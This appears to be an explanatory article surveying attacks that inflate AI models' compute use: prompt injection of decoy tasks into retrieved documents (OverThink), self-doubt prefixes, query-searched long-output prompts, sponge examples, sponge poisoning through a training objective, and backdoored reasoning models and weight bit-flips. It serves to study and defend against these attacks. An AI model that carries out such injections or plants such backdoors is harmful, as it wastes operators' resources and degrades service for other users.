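# Attacks that make AI models waste computing resources, by training and by prompting

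## How a model's computing cost arises and who can raise it

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output, and every request uses the operator's processor time, memory and electricity. A resource-consumption attack deliberately increases that use, and many such attacks leave the model's answers correct. Some attackers send inputs that make the model waste resources, while others tamper with the model before anyone uses it so that it wastes them later.

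A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. Like other language models, it reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model a Wikipedia article and asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model answered that nobody has landed there yet, using 384 tokens. When the researchers added an unrelated calculation to the article and asked again, the model worked through the calculation before giving the same answer, and used 10,624 tokens, almost 28 times as many.

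An accuracy test would pass both runs, since it only compares the final answer with an answer key. Users would probably miss the difference too, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not show them the reasoning tokens. The Mars question is one example of a broader pattern. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, OpenAI's o3-mini went from about 140 reasoning tokens per question to 4,900, a 35-fold rise, and scored 100% both times. The attack is easier to detect on harder material. On a set of murder mysteries, the same model used eight times its normal amount of reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 50%.

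Ratios like these are amplification factors, meaning the amount of a resource the model uses under attack divided by the amount it uses in a baseline case. Because of how inference works, they mean little unless the reader knows which resource was measured and what the baseline was.

### Reading, writing and remembering

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole input in one parallel pass (prefill), then writes the output one token at a time, with another pass through the entire model for each token (decode). Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured the energy each phase uses on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). When they fixed the output at 256 tokens and lengthened the input from 16 tokens to 2,048, energy use stayed at about 440 joules. When they fixed the input length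 instead, energy use rose almost perfectly linearly, by about 1.72 joules for each additional output token.

A processor spends energy on arithmetic and on moving data, and moving data uses more. During prefill, the chip fetches the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and applies them to many tokens at once. During decode, it fetches the weights again for each new token and does only a little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, as the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

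Very long inputs do take extra computation, because a language model compares each token with the others and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) looked for the input length at which this becomes a problem. On efficient serving software, with models of 7 and 8 billion weights, one output token took about as much energy as 850 input tokens when the input was short, and still about 750 when it ran to 112,000 tokens. At that ratio, reading a full-length novel takes about as much energy as writing one paragraph. The exact ratio depends on the setup. Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time, whereas a busy server shares each fetch of the weights among many users, which reduces the energy per output token. On less efficient software, they found ratios of roughly 155 to 220.

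Wang and colleagues found that, for answers of 128 tokens, reading the input took longer than writing the answer once the input passed about 2,000 tokens. An attacker can therefore slow a service down by flooding it with long documents, while adding little to its electricity use.

The third part of the cost is memory. A model stores its context, meaning the input plus everything it has written so far, in a KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook that gains an entry with every token and that the model rereads in full at every step. Servers generate many responses together in a batch. These responses can share one fetch of the weights, but each needs its own cache. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, each token takes about 500 kilobytes, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference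 With KV Offloading* (2026). At that rate, a single request with a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes, which leaves that much less memory for other requests.

Attackers can also raise the energy use of networks that write no text, such as image classifiers. An image classifier does one pass and gives one label, so an attacker cannot make its output longer. But some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can reduce that saving by making more of the network's internal values non-zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, which tampers with training so that a network uses more energy on ordinary inputs while staying accurate.

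### Why the length of the output matters most

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, put the parts together in a simple formula:

energy of a request = fixed energy + (number of output tokens × energy per step)

The fixed part of the cost covers reading the input and setting up. The rest grows with the length of the output, at about the same rate whether the model is reasoning or answering. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of one model on competition mathematics with its "thinking" mode on and off. Energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between the two modes. With thinking on, the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem instead of 5,991, and the energy per problem rose proportionally, from 178 to 313 kilojoules.

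Multiplying a model's output tokens does not necessarily multiply its energy use by the same factor. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave a small model a batch of 16 requests with inputs of about 4,000 tokens each, and raised the output from 10 tokens to 512. Output grew 51-fold, but total energy rose only fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, because fixed energy use made up most of the total for the short responses. Energy per token fell by 90%, so an operator who monitored only that figure would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

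The error can also go the other way. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat with problem-solving on the same model, Qwen 3 32B. Problem-solving took 11 times the tokens but 23 times the energy per response (2,192 joules against 95). The long responses filled the memory, so the server could fit only 128 of them in a batch instead of 512, and each token took more energy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that energy per token also rises within a single response, with the last token of a 2,000-token output taking up to 20% more than the first. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because these studies used different models and set-ups, and their figures for energy per token differ more than a hundredfold.

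Providers also charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, though the gap is smaller. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Output length is a good target because it depends largely on the model's own predictions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including a stop token (called EOS, for "end of sequence", in the papers) that ends the output. The model keeps writing until it produces the stop token or meets another stopping rule, usually a length limit set by the operator. An attacker who can make the stop token less likely, or write a prompt that calls for more text before it, controls output length, the term that matters most in the formula.

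Models learn when to stop largely from examples. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, asked seven models in plain language for extremely long outputs, such as counting to 16,000. The models refused or stopped early, and their outputs averaged under 2,000 tokens. The researchers traced this limit to the longest responses in the models' fine-tuning data. Even without an attack, some of the models in *Towards Green AI* did not stop when they had finished the task and kept producing blank space and formatting characters.

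### Ways into the model

An attacker can interfere with a model's training in several ways. A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and an attacker can reach this stage by publishing text where a crawler will collect it. The model is then fine-tuned on a far smaller set of examples that show how it should behave. Many organisations hire a contractor to do this training, or they download weights that somebody else has published.

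These openings give attackers very different amounts of control. Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with the data it learns from, and some attackers can do nothing else. Gao and colleagues describe a contributor who uploads examples to a commercial fine-tuning service without access to the weights or the training algorithm, and who can only hope that the model learns to waste computation from those examples. Someone who runs the training can also make waste an explicit goal by rewriting the objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise or maximise. In the same study, an attacker who publishes the model changes the objective to make the stop token less likely.

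An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, without training it. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a study of brain-inspired "spiking" networks, describes an earlier attack of this kind, SkipSponge, which adjusts the weights of a finished network. *BitHydra* (2025) flips individual bits of the stored weights. Flipping one bit in Llama3-8B made the output for every test prompt run to the maximum length. However, the attacker must be able to alter the stored weights of the victim's model, which is much harder than contributing data.

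An attacker can use any of the training routes to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an attacker publishes a backdoored reasoning model on a public platform such as Hugging Face, and a developer builds a service on it. The attacker then uses the service as a customer and sends requests that contain the trigger, which make the model reason at great length before it gives a correct answer. Even a developer who measured the model's computing use as well as its accuracy might miss the backdoor, since the test questions would not contain the trigger. The trigger makes the attack harder to detect, but it also means the attacker needs access to the running service as well as to the weights.

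### Attackers and victims

Papers by Gao et al., Cinà et al., Yi et al., Kumar et al. and Zhang et al. together describe most of the positions from which someone can increase the computation a model uses during inference.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some of the training examples | Whoever runs the resulting model |
| Hired trainer | The data and the training procedure | The client who ordered the model |
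| Participant in federated learning, where many parties train one model together | A few of the updates to the model | Everyone who runs the shared model |
| Model publisher | Data, procedure and final weights | The developer who downloads and deploys the model |
| User of a service | Their own requests | The operator, and other users who have to wait |
| Author of a web page or file, or operator of a tool | Text that the model takes in while it works | Whoever pays for the application's tokens |
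| Model provider | The model and the instructions around it | The customer who pays per token |

Unlike the others in the table, the provider in the last row earns income from the waste. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that a dishonest company could make its model needlessly wordy and bill customers for the extra output, though they present this as a scenario and name no company that has done it. Who bears the cost depends largely on the contract. In the Mars example, the person asking may well be on a free or flat-rate plan, in which case the company behind the application absorbs the cost. When the victim's loss comes through the bill for a metered service, security researchers call this denial of wallet.

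### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Attacks with very different entry points can produce similar output, so Zhang and colleagues sort them by output into two types. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and stops normally, but redundant checking or needless detail makes its output much longer than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the model loses the task, its normal stopping point, or both, most clearly when it repeats itself endlessly. Length does not distinguish the two types, since a very long proof may be overthinking and a short loop may already be drift.

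The survey notes that some attacks combine the two mechanisms or switch between them in different settings, and it classifies these attacks by whichever mechanism mainly keeps the output going. The boundary is blurry. The survey counts the attack of Kumar and colleagues as overthinking, yet the model in the Mars example spent most of its effort on a calculation unrelated to Mars. It also lists BitHydra under overthinking, although a model that runs to the length limit on every prompt has lost its normal stopping point. The distinction is still useful because a length limit will eventually stop an endless loop, while a response that ends by itself with a correct answer may never reach the limit.

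### Waste from training and waste from an input

The attacks also differ in where the waste comes from. Some use inputs that provoke waste by exploiting the normal behaviour of a sound model. Inputs built to maximise the energy or time a model spends on them are called sponge examples. Other attacks use training to make the model itself faulty. Sponge poisoning makes it wasteful on every input, while a backdoor makes it wasteful when an input contains the attacker's trigger.

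*BitHydra* argues that a malicious input affects only its own request, while a damaged model affects all its users. That is true when the attacker types the input, but the poisoned article of Kumar and colleagues makes every application that retrieves it use more computing until someone cleans the page. The remaining difference is in the repair. An operator can remove or filter a bad input and keep the model, but a fault in the weights is present on every server that runs the model, and the operator has to find the fault in the weights, retrain the model or replace it.

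## Inputs that make a model do the most work

Many ordinary programs run fast on typical input and very slowly on a few awkward inputs. Programmers usually accept this because the awkward inputs almost never occur by chance. In an algorithmic-complexity attack, someone sends them on purpose. Crosby and Wallach (2003) demonstrated this in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* with hash tables, which programs commonly use to store and look up data.

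A hash table keeps its items in numbered buckets, and a simple formula, the hash function, turns each item into a bucket number. To add an item, the program works out the bucket and compares the new item with whatever is already there, in case it is a duplicate. When the items are well spread, each bucket holds next to nothing, and n insertions take about n steps. Now suppose that every item lands in the same bucket. The program compares the second item with one other, the third with two, and the last with n − 1, so the total is:

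0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2

For 90,000 items, that means about 4 billion comparisons instead of roughly 90,000 steps. Crosby and Wallach computed about that many short strings that all collide in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl. Perl took 6,506 seconds (almost two hours) to store them. Version 5.8.0, which has a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds, so the collisions must have caused the delay. Preparing the attack took about an hour of processor time, and doubling the number of strings would have quadrupled the victim's work.

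The damage depended on how heavily a program relied on the table. Bro, which monitors networks for intruders, dropped 71% of its incoming traffic under an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. Squid, a web cache, slowed only from 10.6 to 14.6 minutes on a batch of 143,000 addresses. According to Crosby and Wallach, the attacker needs a predictable hash function, control over the items that go into it, and a way to get enough of them to the victim.

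The other classic case is regular-expression denial of service. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text. Some matching programs try one way of fitting the pattern after another, so a short string that almost matches can take an extremely long time to reject. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a page of advice for programmers, lists regular expressions as a target alongside hash tables and sorting routines.

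### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for the same gap between average and worst case in neural networks. They kept the input size fixed, so that extra work could not come simply from a bigger input, and found two ways to make a network do more work.

One way to make a model do more work is to leave fewer zeros among its internal values, which uses more energy on chips that skip multiplications by zero. The other is to make the sequences longer. A language model splits unfamiliar words into more pieces, called tokens, than common ones. In one of the paper's examples, a single typing error in a rare 16-letter word raised its token count from four to seven. A strange input can also make a translation model write a much longer translation.

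Lengthening the sequences worked far better. On one English-to-German translation model, ordinary text took about 28 joules per input on a GPU. Sponge examples of the same length took about 875 joules, 31 times as much, and ran for 26 times as long. The researchers had access to the model's internals in this test. An attacker without that access could try sponge examples made for a different model, but these raised GPU energy on three other translators by only 1.8 to 2.8 times. On a model that outputs only a label for whether a sentence is grammatical, energy roughly doubled at most.

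The energy use of image classifiers rose by only 1–3% in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros, and the difference was too small to measure reliably on a GPU. The paper's figures suggest that zero-skipping saved these models little energy to begin with. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, processing natural photographs already took 87% of the energy that the chip would have needed without zero-skipping, so even an image that eliminated the whole saving would have taken only about 15% more energy than a photograph.

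Shumailov and colleagues also tested a live commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about its internals. They sent 50-character inputs and used the response times to search for slower ones. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest input they found took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. That ratio compares the single worst input with an average. It covers only time, because nobody outside Microsoft could see the energy use. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The search took around 200,000 queries. The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft before they published.

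Today's large language models are built differently from the translators of 2020, and *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original method does not carry over to them directly. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on object detectors that make the network propose a very large number of candidate objects, which a later filtering step must sort through. The waste occurs in that filtering step, a conventional algorithm attached to the network, much as it does in attacks on hash tables.

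### How far the analogy goes

Neural networks, like hash tables, need far more computation for the worst-case input than for an average one. This gap matters most to an attacker. Operators plan capacity and set prices around the average, and an attacker can send the worst case as a valid request.

A hash table does more work per item as a bucket fills up, but a fixed network does nearly the same work for every token, whatever the token is. The work per token grows only slowly as the context gets longer. An attacker therefore has to either increase the number of tokens or reduce the share of internal values that the hardware can skip. For language models, increasing the number of tokens can add much more work.

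A model's operator sets a maximum output length, which still limits how much an attacker can increase the output. If a model normally answers in 400 tokens and the limit is 16,000, an input can multiply its output tokens by at most 40. If it normally answers in 4,000 tokens, the maximum is a factor of four. A high amplification factor in a paper can therefore come from a powerful attack, short baseline answers, or a high output limit.

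Within the limit, length depends on how likely the model is to produce its stop token at each step. Suppose that the chance is a constant q and that the limit is R tokens. The expected length is then:

(1 − (1 − q)^R) / q

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a 1-in-500 chance of stopping at each token, the average output is 500 tokens. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the average rises to about 8,000. A real model's chance of stopping changes at every step, but Miao and colleagues use the formula behind these averages as a lower bound on the average output of a model whose chance never goes above q. Attackers therefore focus on the token that ends the output, one of tens of thousands in a model's vocabulary.

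To prevent hash-collision attacks, Crosby and Wallach recommended hash functions with a secret random key, which make collisions unpredictable and add almost no computation for honest users. Long outputs are harder to eliminate because people sometimes want them, for example when a difficult proof or a large program needs that many tokens.

### Prompts that keep a language model writing

Early attacks on large language models targeted the stop token. Engorgio (Dong et al., 2024) uses the model's internals to construct a prompt that makes the stop token less likely throughout the output, so it works only on models whose weights the attacker can obtain. The prompts also look like gibberish, and *ReasoningBomb* (2026) points out that a filter for improbable text catches them easily.

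OverThink, the attack behind the Mars example and the 35-fold rise on SQuAD, needs no access to the model, only to a text that the model will read. Miao and colleagues re-ran OverThink and Engorgio on three open reasoning models, using GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Engorgio made the output 1.3 to 3.4 times as long. Four versions of OverThink had effects ranging from shortening the output slightly to making it 3.4 times as long. The earlier results could still be right, because the models and questions were different, and OverThink was designed for applications that read outside documents, which a bare arithmetic problem doesn't involve. Researchers who present a new attack also have less reason to tune the old ones for the best results. Still, the drop from 35 to 3.4 is a reason not to treat any factor as a fixed property of an attack.

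The newer attacks mostly aim at reasoning models. Chatter Attack adds a prefix to the question that pushes the model to doubt itself from its first words and to keep doubting. One version uses the model's internals, and another works with a limited number of queries. *ReasoningBomb* also provokes very long reasoning, but aims to use prompts that a filter would let through. Its tests covered seven open models and three commercial ones. The table gives average output lengths in tokens. The baseline is the model's output without an attack. The rows for Chatter Attack use GSM8K unless they name another test.

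| Attack | Model and where it ran | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, with access to internals | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, self-hosted | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 |
| Same | gpt-oss-20b, self-hosted | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 |
| Same | QwQ-32B, self-hosted | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 |
| Same, with prompts made for another model | OpenAI's o3, live service | 363 | 798 | 2.2 |
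| Same, with prompts made for another model | DeepSeek-R1, live service | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 |
| Same, through queries only | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, live service | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| Same, through queries only | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
| *ReasoningBomb* | Average over its tests, reasoning tokens only | 1,222 or 4,276, on two sets of ordinary questions | 19,263 | 15.8 or 4.5 |

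The paper on Chatter Attack highlights its maximum factor of 31.5, but that result came from one small model on easy questions. The limit in that test was 16,384 tokens, so the highest possible factor was about 39. The two rows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how much the factor depends on the baseline. The attack added about 2,600 tokens on the easy questions and 7,300 on the hard ones, yet the factor was almost four times as high on the easy ones. An operator who pays by the token would care more about the number of added tokens than about the factor.

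Chatter Attack often prevents a correct answer as well. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because the output reached the length limit before the model had given an answer. In one sample from the paper, the question was how much a babysitter earned for 50 minutes' work. The model instead reasoned about an imaginary encryption algorithm until it had used all 16,384 tokens. The authors call the mechanism self-doubt, but an output like this no longer addresses the question and is closer to unbounded drift than to overthinking. On the live o3 service, where the outputs only about doubled in length, accuracy hardly changed.

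ThinkTrap assumes the least access of these attacks, since the attacker sees only the output text and its length. Li and colleagues queried eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and searched for short prompts that led to very long outputs. On all eight, they reached their test limit of 4,096 tokens. In their conference slides, they put the cost of finding an effective prompt at about $0.10 to $0.50. An earlier attack, described in *Crabs* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, also generated such prompts automatically without access to the model.

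However, ThinkTrap reports lengths as percentages of that 4,096-token limit and doesn't compare them with the models' normal answers, so there is no amplification factor to put in the table. A length of 4,096 tokens isn't unusual for a reasoning model. In tests by Miao and colleagues, QwQ-32B wrote nearly that many on an ordinary set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, without any attack.

Li and colleagues made prompts for a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, then tried them on other models. The outputs of other Llama models stayed below 800 tokens, but the prompts worked well on models from other families that had learned from the same DeepSeek reasoning examples. So the weakness seems to come more from the fine-tuning data than from the underlying model, which fits the earlier finding that models learn from examples when to stop.

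### From long outputs to a slow service

A long output uses the operator's computing resources, but it doesn't necessarily affect other users. ThinkTrap reports that its attack can cut a service's throughput to 1% of normal with fewer than ten requests a minute. The researchers showed this on their own servers, and on commercial services they measured output lengths. The abstract could mislead a quick reader because it puts the throughput claim directly after a sentence about commercial services.

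In the test the paper describes in most detail, Li and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer GPU from 2018. They allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens and sent ten prompts a minute. Each prompt kept the machine busy for around four minutes, so requests arrived far faster than the server could finish them. After about 80 prompts, the KV caches of the unfinished responses had used up the server's memory, and many requests failed.

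The test used Transformers, a general-purpose software library, and the choice of software affects how well such attacks work. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, report that attacks which only lengthen the output are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems because of how those systems organise work. They argue that a serious attacker would target the serving software itself.

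Miao and colleagues ran their test on vLLM, which many real services use. They sent 20 requests a minute to a 7-billion-weight model on one data-centre GPU. When attacks made up a tenth of the traffic in their emulated deployment, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4. Generation speed fell from 79 tokens per second to 60, and the wait for the first token rose from 22 milliseconds to 40. A user would hardly notice the extra 18 milliseconds, but the operator was running about eight times as many requests at once and would need more hardware sooner if traffic grew.

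These results are consistent with the criticism by Wang, Fan and colleagues. On good serving software, a modest number of long outputs takes up capacity and slows everyone a little, and the collapse seems largely due to the weak set-up. A heavier attack could still do more harm. Miao and colleagues saw severe congestion when they raised the share of attack traffic as high as 100% in the same series of tests. None of these papers measured the effect on other customers of a large commercial service, which would have been hard to do ethically.

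### Whether a plain request is enough

All the attacks above take some effort to construct or find an unusual prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *NaturalSloth* that this effort is often unnecessary. They wrote ordinary-looking instructions for impractical and meaningless tasks, then used a group of AI agents to expand these into a larger and more varied collection. The instructions consistently led to excessive output in a wide range of commercial and open models.

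That seems to contradict the 2024 study of poisoned fine-tuning data by Gao and colleagues, in which seven models averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens in response to plain requests for enormous outputs. The older result implied that attackers without special skills posed little threat, but if the newer result is right, anyone with an account can carry out such an attack.

Changes in the models are probably part of the explanation. The 2,000-token ceiling came from the models' fine-tuning data, and developers have since trained reasoning models on far longer responses. Li and colleagues found that ThinkTrap worked on Llama 3.2 but failed on Llama 2 and other early models, which they attributed to the early models' inability to write long responses. Current models also exceed 2,000 tokens without an attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens for tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests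 work at a computer's command line.

Raising a model's output limit has no effect if the model stops before reaching it, as the models in the 2024 study did. The limits became important only once models began writing enough to reach them.

Differences in test design also explain some of the gap. Gao and colleagues asked outright for huge outputs, a request that a model can easily recognise as tedious and decline. Chen and colleagues assembled prompts specifically to cause long outputs, so their results show what a motivated person can achieve with plain language, but are weaker evidence about a typical plain request. They also found that the prompts worked better when combined with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. This suggests that refusals still keep some models from producing the long outputs.

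Other plain requests have had mixed results on recent models. As a comparison, Miao and colleagues told models to be exhaustive and examine every angle. On mathematics questions, the output ranged from slightly shorter than normal to about five times the normal length, and the average never reached 4,000 tokens. Li and colleagues asked open-ended questions and requested a longer explanation, which worked on some models but failed on others, including DeepSeek R1. Even a thorough answer to an arithmetic problem has a natural end, which a pointless task may lack.

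The 2,000-token ceiling seems to be a limitation of 2024 models that no longer protects anyone. It is less clear how reliably a plain request works today and how much careful prompt selection adds. Testing the original 2024 requests and the *NaturalSloth* collection on the same old and new models, under the same output limit, could answer both questions.

### The attacker has to keep sending

Crosby and Wallach's last condition, that the attacker must get enough input to the victim, matters more for language models. A hash table keeps the colliding items and gets slower with each new one, but a language model's server frees the memory once the response finishes or hits the limit. Even a very effective prompt therefore wastes computation only while a model is responding to it. In the ThinkTrap test, the overload lasted because new prompts kept arriving every six seconds.

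The attacker also pays the provider for each request. At the $10 per million output tokens that Li and colleagues list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an output of 4,096 tokens adds about four cents to the bill. The attack makes more sense against free services and flat-rate subscriptions, but the attacker then needs accounts, has to stay under the rate limits and leaves a record of every prompt. The old prompts may stop working when the provider replaces the model, as the poor transfer between Llama models suggests.

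An attacker can plant a computation-heavy input in a web page or a tool's output so that other people send it to the model, but it still reaches only the applications that happen to read it. An attacker who can interfere with training avoids most of these limits. After the kind of sponge poisoning that Cinà and colleagues introduced, requests from the victim's own users waste energy.

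## Training a network to use more energy on every input

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, which multiply the numbers they receive by learned weights and add up the results. In many networks, each sum goes through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron fires if its activation is not zero.

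The next layer multiplies these activations by its own weights. When an activation is zero, the product is also zero, so the chip doesn't need to do the multiplication. Ordinary hardware does it anyway, but some accelerators (chips built for neural networks) detect the zero and skip the multiplication, along with part of the memory traffic it would have caused. Skipping it doesn't change the network's answer. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Albericio and colleagues, who found that 44% of the operations in the networks they examined involved a zero. Their chip design skipped these operations and processed 1.37 times as many inputs in the same time.

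Sponge poisoning removes this saving. Cinà and colleagues posted their paper on the attack in 2022 and published a journal version in 2025. In their main scenario, a client hires the attacker to train a network. The delivered network passes the client's accuracy check, but far more of its neurons fire on every image, leaving few zeros for the accelerator to skip.

### The objective and the energy measure

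Normal training adjusts the weights to make one number as small as possible. That number, the task loss, measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. In sponge poisoning, the attacker minimises a different number:

task loss − λ × energy measure

The task loss keeps the answers accurate. The energy measure, multiplied by a weight λ, is subtracted from that loss. Because the measure grows with the number of firing neurons, training can lower the total by making more of them fire. A high λ makes the network use more energy, but beyond some point its accuracy suffers. An attacker can choose a lower λ to keep the network under the client's specified energy limit.

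Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, called updates. The attacker uses the altered objective for only some of the updates and the ordinary one for the rest, and does not change the images or their labels. So despite its name, sponge poisoning cannot be carried out by someone who can only contribute data. Cinà and colleagues list that case for future research.

The earlier work on sponge examples had used the size of the activations to measure energy, but size is a poor guide to how much work a zero-skipping chip does. Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one outputs 10 and the rest output zero, the chip has one activation to process, whereas if all four output 1, it has four. The sum of the squares, a standard measure of size, is 100 in the first case and only 4 in the second, so an attacker who maximised it would favour the case that uses less energy. Large activations also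 conflict with weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights. Counting the nonzero activations avoids both problems, since the count rises whenever another neuron fires, however weakly.

Cinà and colleagues tried the size measure in training, and it failed. In one test, a large network called VGG16 learned to sort photographs of faces. Its energy use fell by about a quarter, and its accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%. On two other sets of images, the size measure changed energy use by 5% at most. Counting nonzero values also has a drawback, because the count jumps when a value leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore used a smooth approximation of the count.

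### Results and the built-in ceiling

The main experiments used two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and VGG16 with about 138 million. The researchers trained both on three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), GTSRB (German road signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (celebrities' faces in eight classes, based on make-up, smiles and open mouths). They altered 5% or 15% of the updates and estimated energy use with the simulated accelerator that Shumailov and colleagues had written for their sponge examples.

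The simulator's output is an energy ratio, which is the energy a network uses with zero-skipping divided by the energy it would use without. A ratio of 0.6 means that skipping saves 40%. At a ratio of 1 it saves nothing, and the ratio can't go any higher, because the chip is then already doing every multiplication. The clean network's ratio therefore determines the most that the attack can achieve:

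highest possible amplification factor = 1 / clean energy ratio

For VGG16 on CelebA, the clean network's ratio was 0.627, so an attack could increase its energy use by a factor of at most 1/0.627, or about 1.6. The attack raised the ratio to 0.984, a factor of 1.57. The table shows this result and the other five, all with 15% of the updates altered and the stronger of two settings for λ.

| Network and images | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy, as a multiple of the clean network's | Ceiling |
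|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

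Cinà and colleagues write that the attack can almost cancel the benefit of the accelerator. This is true on CelebA, where the attack removed more than 90% of the energy saving, but on CIFAR-10 it removed only about two-thirds.

Altering 5% of the updates instead of 15% lowered the multiples by less than 0.02. The choice of λ mattered more. With the weaker setting, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used only 1.12 times as much energy as the clean model. The researchers take the 5% result as a sign that the attack would also work in federated learning, where an attacker may control only a few of the participants. But they altered updates within one ordinary training run. A federated system combines updates from many parties, which could dilute the attacker's updates or perhaps make them stand out.

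The poisoned CelebA networks were two to three percentage points more accurate than the clean ones. Cinà and colleagues suspect this is because using more neurons, each with smaller weights, gives the network smoother boundaries between classes. A client who compared the two versions of VGG16 on accuracy alone would have picked the poisoned one.

Accuracy sometimes fell further when other researchers ran the attack. In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) used the original code with the same settings for every network. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave results close to the original ones, using 22.6% more energy and losing about one point of accuracy. VGG16 on the road signs used 25.8% more energy, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, which a client would surely have noticed. Cinà and colleagues had tuned the attack separately for each dataset, which probably explains most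 of the difference, and an attacker would have to do the same.

The ceiling of 1.6 is specific to this network and dataset. The more zeros a clean network produces, the more an attack can raise its energy use, and te Lintelo and colleagues cite an estimate that very sparse networks can run on less than a tenth of the energy of dense ones. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) applied the same kind of objective to models that interpret sensor readings. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, gives the energy overhead in that study as roughly fourfold. If that figure compares poisoned with clean energy on a zero-skipping chip, the clean models must have been using about a quarter of the energy they would need with no zeros to skip.

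### Tests on phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones, which, unlike a simulated chip, have batteries to drain. They poisoned two small classifiers designed for mobile devices, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, and wrote an Android app that classified images continuously for roughly half an hour. The phones were in flight mode with dimmed screens.

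On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a recent processor at the time, a run with the clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery, while runs with the more strongly poisoned versions used 20% or 21%. For MobileNetV2, poisoning raised battery use from 16% to 20%. On the older Snapdragon 845, the increases were two or three percentage points, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from them. They argue that newer phones may be more vulnerable because their accelerators normally save more energy, so poisoning can eliminate a larger saving.

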